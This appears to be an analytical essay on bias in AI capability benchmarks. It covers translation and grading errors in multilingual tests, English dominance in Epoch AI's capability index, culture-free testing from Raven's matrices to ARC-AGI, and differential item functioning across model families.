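Bad translation and careless grading can account for nearly the whole gap between a model's scores in English and in another language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated by people into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6 per cent in English but only 80 per cent in French. The grading program was built for English number formats and misread 2.000, a French way of writing two thousand. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points. The questions also contained errors. In one German problem, "5 less than" the price of a watermelon had become "5 times less". Correcting the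 questions added 8.4 points in French and 2 in English, which left a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

The correction method probably favoured small gaps between languages. Peter and colleagues retranslated the questions that most strong models had failed, then repeated the process or reworded the English original if models still failed. This could also have removed correct phrases that models found hard to understand. The best models also ended up so close to 100 per cent that the test could barely show a gap. A weaker model, GPT OSS 20B, still showed one, scoring 99.6 per cent in English and 81.2 per cent in Swahili.

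Running each task several times helps to separate faulty questions from the model's own mistakes, because a model usually fails a mistranslated task every time. In OmnilingualGAIA2, one task asks for events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed all three attempts in each language. Among tasks the model could do in English but never in the other language, translation caused 59 per cent of the failures. Where it sometimes succeeded in the other language, 75 per cent of the failures were its own mistakes.

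Overall, Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the model, 35 per cent to translation and 10 per cent to the grader. For its 14-point gap on a single attempt, those shares are roughly 8, 5 and 1 points. An AI system assigned the causes, but human reviewers agreed with it in 128 of 140 cases.

Models' errors on local exams come mostly from missing knowledge. Skorobogat and colleagues classified every error that one large Qwen model made on INCLUDE in 11 languages. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96 per cent of the errors were gaps in knowledge rather than misunderstandings of the question. The models they studied also reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question.

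A model may also know a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested this with ECLeKTic, which takes facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and asks about them in eleven others. They asked each question ten times in each language and fitted

success rate in other languages = m × success rate in the source language

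where an m of 1 means that everything carries over. Across 20 models, m averaged 0.79 when the two languages shared a script and 0.62 when they did not.

Weaker comprehension shows most clearly in mathematics, where local facts are irrelevant. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), DeepSeek V3's rate of language misunderstandings was below 10 per cent in every high-resource language but 62 per cent in Twi, which is spoken in Ghana, while its rate of arithmetic errors stayed about the same.

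| Cause | Sign | Bias or lack of capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad translation or grading | Most models fail every time, and a native speaker's correction restores the score | Bias |
| Missing local knowledge | The model also fails when asked in English | A real lack, but a source of bias in a general index if the questions favour one country |
| Knowledge that doesn't carry over | The model succeeds only in the source language | A real lack for people who use the other language |
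| Weaker comprehension or reasoning | The model fails a correctly translated problem that needs no local facts, but solves it in English | A real lack in that language, but a source of bias if the score stands for reasoning in general |

Only the first of these is bias regardless of what the score is used for. For example, poor comprehension of Twi should lower the score of an assistant meant for customers in Ghana, but it should not lower a model's score for algebra.

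### The languages in the ECI

Epoch AI's list of 59 benchmarks gives their names but not their languages, so the grouping below is based on what the benchmarks are known to contain. Uncertain cases are listed as unknown.

| Group | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English, drawn from or modelled on US exams, school curricula or contests | 5 | MMLU, ARC (the science quiz), ScienceQA, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME |
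| Other questions or tasks in English | 27 | Including GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA Verified, four FrontierMath entries, GDPval, HellaSwag and TriviaQA |
| Code and technical work, normally with English instructions | 14 | Including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Cybench and WeirdML |
| Pictures, puzzles or chess positions | 5 | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, Chess Puzzles, GeoBench, VPCT |
| Unknown | 8 | CL-bench, CL-bench Life, DeepResearchBench, DTBench, LMCA, Mystery Game Puzzles, OSWorld 2.0, ProofBench |

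At least 32 of the 59 are therefore in English only, and including the technical group would probably bring the number to 46. None of the multilingual benchmarks discussed above is on the list. The closest to an exception is a part of BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) about errors in translations from German. GDPval is not an exam, but OpenAI chose its occupations from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Epoch AI's criteria for selecting benchmarks include diversity but don't mention language or culture.

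These counts are not weights in Epoch AI's fit, and MMLU, ARC and ScienceQA matter mainly for old models. Even on MMLU, the cultural effect is limited. If a model scored, say, 5 points lower on the culturally sensitive questions than its ability warranted, its MMLU score would fall by 0.28 × 5 = 1.4 points, and MMLU is one of dozens of benchmarks.

The missing languages matter more than the American questions. The ECI measures what models can do when people address them in English, so a developer's work on Hindi or Tigrinya raises a model's ECI score only if it also raises the model's English scores.

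### Whether mathematics and code escape the problem

Much of the index consists of mathematics and code, and the evidence mostly supports the view that the content of these questions depends little on culture. Only 2 per cent of MMLU's questions in science, technology and mathematics were culturally sensitive, and the best models' gaps on MGSM almost disappeared after correction. Skorobogat and colleagues found that six models' scores on translated problems from the AIME, a US mathematics contest, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their scores on a later AIME in English. Adding the translated version to the ECI would therefore give Epoch AI little new information about strong models.

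The reply is weaker for models that don't understand the question, as with DeepSeek V3 in Twi, and for work with many steps. The tasks in OmnilingualGAIA2 mostly involve emails and appointments and require little local knowledge, yet every model lost at least 8.8 points. The models took the wrong number of actions or wrote an unsatisfactory response more often than they made errors in counting or categorising, which were rare. There is less evidence on programming from instructions in other languages, but long programming tasks also depend on reading instructions and choosing actions.

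Preferring mathematics and code is itself a norm. An index can depend less on culture by leaving out law, history and conversation, but it then covers less of what people use AI for. Skorobogat and colleagues compared the same six models' test scores with their user ratings on LMArena, where people judge models' answers. Scores on the translated AIME problems (a rank correlation of −0.09) and INCLUDE (−0.26) did not predict the ratings, but scores on a test of translating passages into another language and back did, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures are imprecise because they come from only six models, in three closely related pairs.

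The language gap also changes over time, so it affects trends as well as rankings. Bajpai and colleagues found that median m rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones on corrected MGSM problems, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. They acknowledge that models may have seen some of these questions in training. They found no comparable improvement on ECLeKTic.

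If English scores on MMLU-ProX-Lite rose from 70 to 85 per cent (illustrative figures), those values of m would imply a rise from about 53 to 79 per cent in the other languages. An index based on English would then show a gain of 15 points, while the gain in the other languages would be 26 points.

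## Trying to remove culture from a test, from Cattell's figures to ARC-AGI

Test designers can try to exclude language and local knowledge by using only shapes. Psychologists tried this with people in the 1930s and 1940s. AI researchers have tried it with machines since 2019, using the ARC-AGI puzzles, and have run into several of the same problems.

### What Cattell and Raven took out

The psychologist Raymond Cattell thought existing intelligence tests relied too heavily on verbal ability and acquired skills. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) describes his "culture-free" test, which had seven non-verbal subtests and in which the examiner explained the tasks with worked examples instead of spoken instructions. Cattell also coined the terms fluid and crystallised ability.

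Cattell never thought that a score contained ability alone. In the early 1940s, he and his colleagues wrote a person's performance on an intelligence test as

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

where G is inherited general ability and dG the part that the environment develops. The term c is how close the person's upbringing is to the culture in which the designer expressed the test, and t is familiarity with tests. The rest are fluctuations in ability (f) and in motivation (fv), chance error (e) and special abilities (K). Removing words and school facts should reduce the influence of c, but it does nothing about t. When Cattell's group compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests, they judged a rival, the Arthur Performance Test, to be the most culture-free and Cattell's own test the second.

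The British psychologist John C. Raven had more practical reasons for avoiding words. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) reports that he needed a test for a study of intellectual disability that took him to homes, schools and workplaces. Some participants could not read, and some workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions. His matrices are 60 patterns, each with a piece missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from six or eight options. In *Matrix Tests* (1940), Raven called the test "independent of language and training" and reported satisfactory results with deaf children and Spanish refugees. He set no time limit because he wanted to measure accuracy rather than speed, although timed versions exist.

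Raven kept the printed page, the rows and columns, and the list of options with one right answer. Each set of 12 items also starts with very easy ones, and Raven wrote that this order "provides the necessary training" for the harder ones. A score therefore depends partly on how much someone learns from the first few items, and people who have seen similar puzzles have less to learn.

### One matrix item, step by step

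*A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests* (Fox and Mitchum, 2013) gives an easy example in which every figure is made of identical dots. The table shows each figure's width and height in dots.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 wide, 3 tall | 2 wide, 3 tall | 3 wide, 3 tall |
| Middle | 1 wide, 2 tall | 2 wide, 2 tall | 3 wide, 2 tall |
| Bottom | 1 wide, 1 tall | 2 wide, 1 tall | ? |

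The figures get one dot wider from left to right and one dot shorter from top to bottom. The missing figure is therefore a single row of three dots.

Gonthier (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, divides solving a matrix into seven steps and argues that culture can affect every one, even though the task looks like pure logic. The steps for the dots are below.

| Step | What the solver does | What this takes for granted |
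|---|---|---|
| Explore the page | Starts at the top left and follows the rows | Reading from left to right. Readers of Arabic tend to start on the right, where the bottom row begins with the gap |
| Break up each figure | Sees separate dots | A habit of analysing patterns into parts |
| Record the details | Counts the dots across and down | That exact numbers matter |
| Match the parts | Treats dots in neighbouring figures as the same kind of thing | Shared categories, usually with names |
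| Compare | Notices a change of width and ignores flaws in the printing | Agreement about which differences count |
| Find the rule | Reads neighbouring figures as stages in a series, and expects every row to follow the same rule | Experience of formats such as comics and spreadsheets |
| Answer | Picks one option and points to it or writes its number | Familiarity with tests |

Reading direction matters more in harder items, such as those where the third figure is the sum of the first two. Some testers in Arabic-speaking countries therefore print the matrices in mirror image.

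Test-takers also still use language to think about the figures. People usually match shapes by name, which is harder if their language uses one word for several shapes or has no word for one of them. A researcher who filmed children in Central Africa working on Raven's matrices saw many of them talking themselves through the items, mostly in a mixture of English and their first language.

### Why the claim weakened

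Gonthier's review gives examples of people who reason well in words but struggle with abstract figures. Ugandan student nurses and technical students approached verbal tests much as English students did, but had great difficulty copying patterns with coloured blocks. Teenagers in Ghana scored fairly close to an English sample on Raven's matrices, but only after a lot of practice with the format. But in one study, Māori men outscored Western men by almost one standard deviation on a block test, which Gonthier attributes to their familiarity with a similar traditional art form.

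Gonthier concedes that nobody knows how much each of these differences contributes to scores. Many of the examples come from remote groups with little experience of print, and the effects are probably smaller between people who went to similar schools. The review is a strong argument against treating a gap in average scores as a gap in ability, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is.

The rise in scores between generations did more damage, because it happened within single countries. If removing words and facts had removed culture, scores on figure tests should have been the most stable. Instead, they rose about twice as fast as scores on tests of knowledge. Fox and Mitchum explain this with puzzles like the following, which has letters in place of their symbols:

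XYZ : ZXY :: TXT : YY_

The answer is X, because each letter then appears twice on each side of the double colon. Nothing about the letter X suggests that it is half of a pair, so the solver has to ignore the identity of the letters and look for a more abstract role. Fox and Mitchum argue that modern life taught people to do this. They found that people born around 1940 had worked out more of the rules in Raven's matrices than people born around 1990 with the same total score.

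The two generations in that comparison also differed in age. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014) therefore compared groups of the same age, tested 20 years apart, on tests in which people continue a series of letters or words. Measurement invariance failed again, because the later group handled more abstract relations than members of the earlier group with the same overall ability.

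Armstrong and Woodley (2013) liken the generational gains to the improvement people show when they retake a test, and note that Raven's matrices are especially sensitive to both. Across 14 tests, those that depended more on rules had larger generational gains, with a correlation of about 0.6. In *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?* (2015), Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg tracked the eye movements of 35 people solving a hard version of the matrices and concluded that gains from training may come from better strategy instead of higher intelligence.

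Even a test without facts contains a short list of rules and a way of looking for them, which people can learn and then use on every item. Hogrefe, a test publisher, still describes *Cattell's Fluid Intelligence Test, Scale 2 (CFT 20-R)* as culture-fair. But Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) write in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that all attempts at culture-free formats "basically failed".

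### Chollet's test for machines

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet raises a different concern, that developers can give a system almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and so probably has a good general ability to learn. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers worked out how it should play. Testing skill at a fixed task therefore doesn't measure a machine's general ability to learn, even though it works for people.

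Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and links the distinction to Cattell's fluid and crystallised abilities. In a much simplified form, the definition is

efficiency = skill × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

where priors are what the system starts with and experience is what it has since met. Suppose that two systems reach the same skill on equally novel tasks and both have priors of 1, but one needed 1 unit of experience and the other 9 (illustrative figures). The denominators are 2 and 10, so the first system is five times as efficient.

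A fair comparison between people and machines therefore has to control for priors. Chollet tried to restrict ARC, the original version of ARC-AGI, to "core knowledge", which developmental psychologists believe people have from birth or soon after:

- objects hold together, persist and affect one another by contact
- some things act in pursuit of goals
- small quantities can be counted and compared
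- shapes have basic geometric properties, such as symmetry and being inside or outside something

Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. There are no answer options, so solvers can't eliminate wrong answers without understanding the pattern, as people can in Raven's matrices. Official scores come from tasks that the maintainers keep from the public. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the benchmark, describes the most closely guarded set as "theoretically free from leakage".

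### Three versions and their scores

ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for five years. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached high scores, but each task cost roughly $2,000. Mike Knoop, who founded the non-profit ARC Prize with Chollet to run the benchmark, credits reasoning models for the breakthrough, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026).

ARC Prize (2025) responded in March 2025 with ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids but made the tasks harder for reasoning models. Language models without reasoning scored zero, and public reasoning systems scored below 10 per cent. By the end of 2025, the best entry in the ARC Prize competition, which limits computing power, had reached 24 per cent at $0.20 per task. Knoop says that models from November and December 2025 that could work as coding agents then beat ARC-AGI-2.

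ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes the game and how many actions they take. The tasks leave out language, trivia and cultural symbols, according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. At first, even the best models failed almost completely. The blogger ddxgz notes in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18. On 2 September, just over five months after the launch, GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent.

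These are some of the autumn 2026 scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, with the human results ARC Prize has published for each version.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
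| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| People | 97% and 98% (two testers, on the private tasks) | At least two people solved every task | People can solve every game |

Ten of the models that ARC Prize lists share the top score of 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, so that version can no longer rank them.

The human results for ARC-AGI-2 show that some people can solve each task, but not how well a typical person would do. Between two and ten people tried each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. A task that eight out of ten people failed would therefore still count as solvable.

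On ARC-AGI-3, a model's score depends heavily on the scaffold that connects it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,098, with the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The same model scored 99.9 per cent, for $18,817, with a second scaffold that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Reducing its reasoning effort from the maximum to low cut the score to 17.5 per cent with the standard scaffold but barely changed it with the second.

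ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. Even if the $18,817 run had covered all 135 games in the benchmark, it would have cost $139 per game. But at maximum effort with the second scaffold, the model used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. That baseline came from about 500 members of the public.

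ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes. All of GPT-6 Astra's published runs cost more, so whether the benchmark counts as solved depends partly on a spending limit.

### What the grids still assume

ARC's files store each grid as lists of numbers. A person sees these as coloured squares, but a language model may read them as text, in which vertically adjacent squares are far apart. Like the pencils and wire that Serpell gave to British and Zambian children, the medium may give one group an advantage unrelated to reasoning ability.

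The core-knowledge list also includes abilities that Gonthier found to vary, such as counting and geometry. Some languages have hardly any number words, and speakers of some Mayan and Tamil languages treat a shape and its mirror image as the same. Chollet would answer that core knowledge concerns what infants can perceive, whatever words they later learn, and that the priors are at least explicit. Stating the priors is an improvement on Raven, who called his test independent of training even though its easy first items supplied some training. But a puzzle can draw on innate abilities and still have an unfamiliar format. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize tested more than 400 people in San Diego for ARC-AGI-2, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Their success doesn't show that coloured grids are equally easy for people who rarely see a screen.

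Using human priors is also a choice about what to measure. Chollet set out to measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". A machine that lacked our sense of objects but learned quickly in other domains would score low, which is the correct result under that definition. But when an index of general capability includes ARC-AGI, the same low score counts as a lack of general capability.

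### Whether the puzzles can stay unfamiliar

Hidden tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, but its developer can still train it on similar tasks. Developers have plenty of opportunity and motive to do this for ARC-AGI. By the time ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, players and AI systems had already completed more than a million games. Five AI companies sponsor ARC Prize's development of ARC-AGI-3, and a near-perfect score is good publicity.

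The designers' main defence is variety. Raven's matrices reuse a few rules, so learning those rules helps on the whole test. Kamradt says that each of the 1,000 or more tasks in ARC-AGI-2 requires a new skill. For ARC-AGI-3, TBPN Digest reports that Knoop rejected an approach in which AI companies could record the public games and use patterns from them to do better on the private ones.

The scores suggest that variety within a version is not enough to measure a general ability to deal with novelty. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have identical scores on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but they are 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. If the first two versions measured that general ability, the two models should have done about equally well on the new kind of task in the third. The choice of scaffold may account for part of the gap. One developer may also have prepared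 its model for games and the other only for grids, or ARC-AGI-3 may require abilities, such as exploration, that the grids never tested.

ARC Prize publishes costs and counts actions, which measure the resources and experience a model uses during the test. The denominator in Chollet's formula also includes all the experience the model gained in training, which developers rarely disclose. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether a perfect score came from a model that learns new games very efficiently or from one whose developer trained it on thousands of practice games.

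Chollet argued in 2019 that when researchers write a program that wins at chess, the program's skill is evidence of the researchers' intelligence. He concluded that no single task can show that a machine is intelligent, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. He was replying to the complaint that sceptics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine passes a test, which he said confuses the process of intelligence with its product.

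ARC Prize gives a similar answer about GPT-6 Astra in a statement that Chollet reviewed before publication. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says that solving ARC-AGI-3 was never meant to prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so the maintainers expect to replace each version. They are considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

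This is a consistent defence of using ARC-AGI to find things that people can do and machines can't, but a weaker defence of using its scores to measure the pace of progress. The designers choose tasks on which current models fail, so scores on every version start near zero and have plenty of room to rise. An index built from such benchmarks will overrepresent the abilities that were weakest when the benchmarks were designed, and these may improve unusually fast once developers focus on them.

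Scores are probably most informative in the first days of a new version, before anyone has trained for it. If testers ran saved models from several different years at that point, the format would be new to all of them, and practice would explain less of the difference between their scores. This period is getting shorter. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than one, and ARC-AGI-3 about five months.

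## Checking that a score means the same for different developers' models

Two models can reach the same total by answering different questions correctly. If one gains its marks in law and the other in physics, only the second is much use to a physicist. Psychometricians most often look for such differences between groups of test takers, called differential item functioning (DIF), with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. The statisticians Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised it in 1959 for studies of disease, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted it to test questions in 1988.

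### Comparing matched models on one question

Suppose that strong models answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 50 per cent, regardless of who made them. If group A has 80 strong models out of 100 and group B has 20 out of 100, A will get 74 per cent right and B 56 per cent. The whole gap comes from A having more strong models, since the question is equally hard for models of the same strength in both groups.

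The analyst therefore sorts the models into levels by total score, compares the groups at each level and pools the results. The comparison uses odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. An odds ratio of 1 means matched models from both groups do equally well. Here is an illustrative case with two levels and 50 responses per group at each level.

| Total score | A right | A wrong | B right | B wrong | Odds ratio |
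|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 | (40 × 20) / (10 × 30) = 2.67 |
| Low | 25 | 25 | 15 | 35 | (25 × 35) / (25 × 15) = 2.33 |

To pool the levels, the analyst divides each product by the number of responses at that level (100 here) and adds them up before taking the ratio:

pooled odds ratio = (8 + 8.75) / (3 + 3.75) = 2.48

At the same total score, group A's odds of a right answer are about two and a half times group B's. ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE admissions test, converts the ratio to a scale called delta:

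delta = −2.35 × ln(2.48) = −2.14

The minus sign means the question is harder for group B. ETS treats a delta below 1 in size as negligible and one of 1.5 or more as large, so −2.14 counts as large DIF. For its most serious class, ETS also requires the delta to be significantly beyond 1. The standard error here is about 0.72, so −2.14 is about 1.57 standard errors beyond −1, just short of the usual 1.645. Twice as many responses in the same proportions would be enough to meet this requirement.

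On a curve like the ECI's, the logarithm of the odds ratio, here 0.909, equals the slope times the difference in the question's difficulty between the groups. If the question had ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, it would be 0.909 / 0.21 = 4.3 points harder for group B. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, it would be 11.4 points harder.

Matched models have the same total, so if group A does better on one question, it must do worse on others. The procedure can therefore show that two groups gain their points on different questions, but not that one group's totals are too high. Biased questions also distort the totals used for matching, so many analysts run the procedure again without the questions it flagged the first time. Even then, they can miss a question on which A does better among strong models and B does better among weak ones, because the odds ratios roughly cancel.

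### Many models, few families

The standard error above assumes that the 50 responses in each cell are independent. That is reasonable for pupils sitting an exam, but many AI models are variants of one another and make the same mistakes. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 models with downloadable weights from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only 869 were distinct, and the collection covered just 50 combinations of base family and size.

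A formula from survey sampling shows how much this matters:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of responses, m the number of variants per base model and r the correlation between variants' answers. Suppose that the 50 responses come from five base models with ten variants each, and that r is 0.5 (illustrative figures). The effective number is 50 / 5.5, or about 9. The standard error of the delta rises from 0.72 to 1.70, and −2.14 is then easily explained by chance. Testing 100 variants of each of the same five base models would raise the effective number only to 10.

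A comparison between countries has even fewer independent data points, because a developer's choices affect all of its models. Suppose an analyst suspects a benchmark of favouring American models, and has results from three American and three Chinese developers. There are 20 ways to pick which three of the six developers score highest, so chance alone would put the three American ones on top 1 time in 20. With 59 benchmarks to check, about three would look biased even if none were.

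### The MMLU audit

Paquin and Jain used the 1,000 models' answers to all 14,042 questions in MMLU. They fitted one IRT model with a single ability and another with separate abilities for STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and for all other subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965.

The correlation is reliably below 1, and the statistical model with two abilities better predicted the answers that Paquin and Jain had held back. But it raised the probability of each observed answer by a factor of only about 1.0003, on average over 703,696 answers. For most of these AI models, one number summarises MMLU performance almost as well as two. The exceptions include Qwen2-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its ability in other subjects. Only 22 per cent of MMLU's questions are on STEM, so that strength adds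 little to its total score.

In the audit, 46 of the 50 models with the best totals were also in the top 50 for non-STEM questions, but only 39 were in the top 50 for STEM. Someone who used the total to choose 50 models for scientific work would therefore miss 22 per cent of the top 50 for STEM.

Paquin and Jain's checks weaken this as evidence of a distinct STEM ability. When they replaced the STEM questions with the same number of random ones, 14.4 per cent of the top 50 still dropped out. Random sets of 19 whole subjects, the number that count as STEM, displaced 22.4 per cent, about as many as the STEM subjects did. The STEM figure still matters to someone who needs a model for scientific work, and it rose to 28.8 per cent after they removed duplicates.

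They also conclude that MMLU mainly measures fact retrieval, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They predicted each question's difficulty from nine features of its wording, such as the density of names and the depth of the reasoning. Together, the features explained under 4 per cent of the variation in difficulty, and by the strictest test only one related to difficulty differently in STEM than in other subjects.

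To compare families, Paquin and Jain divided the models into ten ability levels and applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, using 319 models from Meta's Llama family as the reference group. The table shows the share of questions with moderate or large DIF.

| Family compared with Llama | Share of MMLU questions with DIF |
|---|---|
| Solar (South Korea) | 44.9% |
| Mixtral (France) | 42.9% |
| Yi (China) | 30.2% |

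The share was about 7 percentage points higher among STEM questions for all three families, and the gap remained when Paquin and Jain repeated the matching with only the 4,714 questions that had shown no DIF for any family. The Chinese family differed least from Llama, so these results give no sign of a simple national divide. However, DIF is easier to detect in larger groups, so the percentages can't be used to rank the families by how unusual they are. Near-identical variants will also have made some chance differences look significant.

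Matching models on their total scores means that Solar's advantages on some questions offset its disadvantages on others, so even a share of 45 per cent doesn't show that MMLU's totals are unfair to Solar. But the ranking could change a great deal if a new edition kept only the questions that favour one family.

### From questions to whole benchmarks

Many benchmarks publish only average scores, so someone analyzing an index usually has to compare whole benchmarks. At that level, the equivalent of DIF is a residual, the difference between a model's score on a benchmark and the score expected from its overall capability.

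Ho and colleagues found that the residuals differed by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

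One such surplus has little effect on an index, as with drift in a single benchmark. In an illustrative case, a model scores 68 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, where its capability predicts 60 per cent. On that benchmark, it performs like a model 3.5 index points more capable. If the benchmark is one of ten equally informative ones, the surplus raises the model's index by about a third of a point.

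In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns across all developers at once, using a principal component analysis of models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembles general capability. These are the largest weights in the second component.

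| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predict how objects will move from a picture | −0.28 |
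| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

Burnham's colleague recognised the pattern as Claude, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models with the highest scores on it all came from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI.

The component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, so it is far from certain. Burnham also had to fill in each missing score from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, these were probably often other Claude models, which would make the family look more uniform than it is.

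If the pattern is real, it affects the ECI's scale as well as its rankings. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, the lower anchor is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is among the five models with the most Claudiness. The upper anchor, GPT-5, is among the five with the least. Adding more tests of computer use should therefore bring the anchors closer together in raw capability, which would widen every other gap between models when measured in ECI points.

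### How far Chinese models trail American ones

American companies have made every model at the top of the ECI since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months, in data through December 2025. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Epoch AI calculates the gap for each day by taking the best Chinese score and counting how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level. It treats scores within one point as equal.

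A bias in points becomes a bias in months once it is divided by the pace of progress. Suppose that the index understates every Chinese model by 3 points, perhaps because it tests models almost entirely in English, and that the best models improve by 15 points a year (both figures are illustrative):

3 / 15 × 12 = 2.4 months

A true gap of 4.6 months would then look like 7 months. The error in months shrinks when progress is faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the ECI by November 2026. That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. At that pace, a 3-point bias equals 1.9 months of progress.

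The error in any one comparison can be larger, because the leading score rises in jumps. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released on 24 September 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level on 16 April with 146.8, so by Epoch AI's rule Qwen3-Max was 5.3 months behind. If its true score had been 3 points higher, at 148.3, GPT-5, released on 7 August, would have been the first model to pass it, and the gap would have been 1.6 months, which is 3.7 months shorter. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, so random error alone could have had a larger effect, though unlike a bias it tends to average out over many models.

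The choice of benchmarks has made an even larger difference. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The model matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's own tests it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

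CAISI estimated capability from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, using a simple form of IRT in which every task has the same slope. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards against picking them to suit a conclusion, but its equal weighting of cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics is still a norm. These are its main results, in per cent except for the last row.

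| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
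| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

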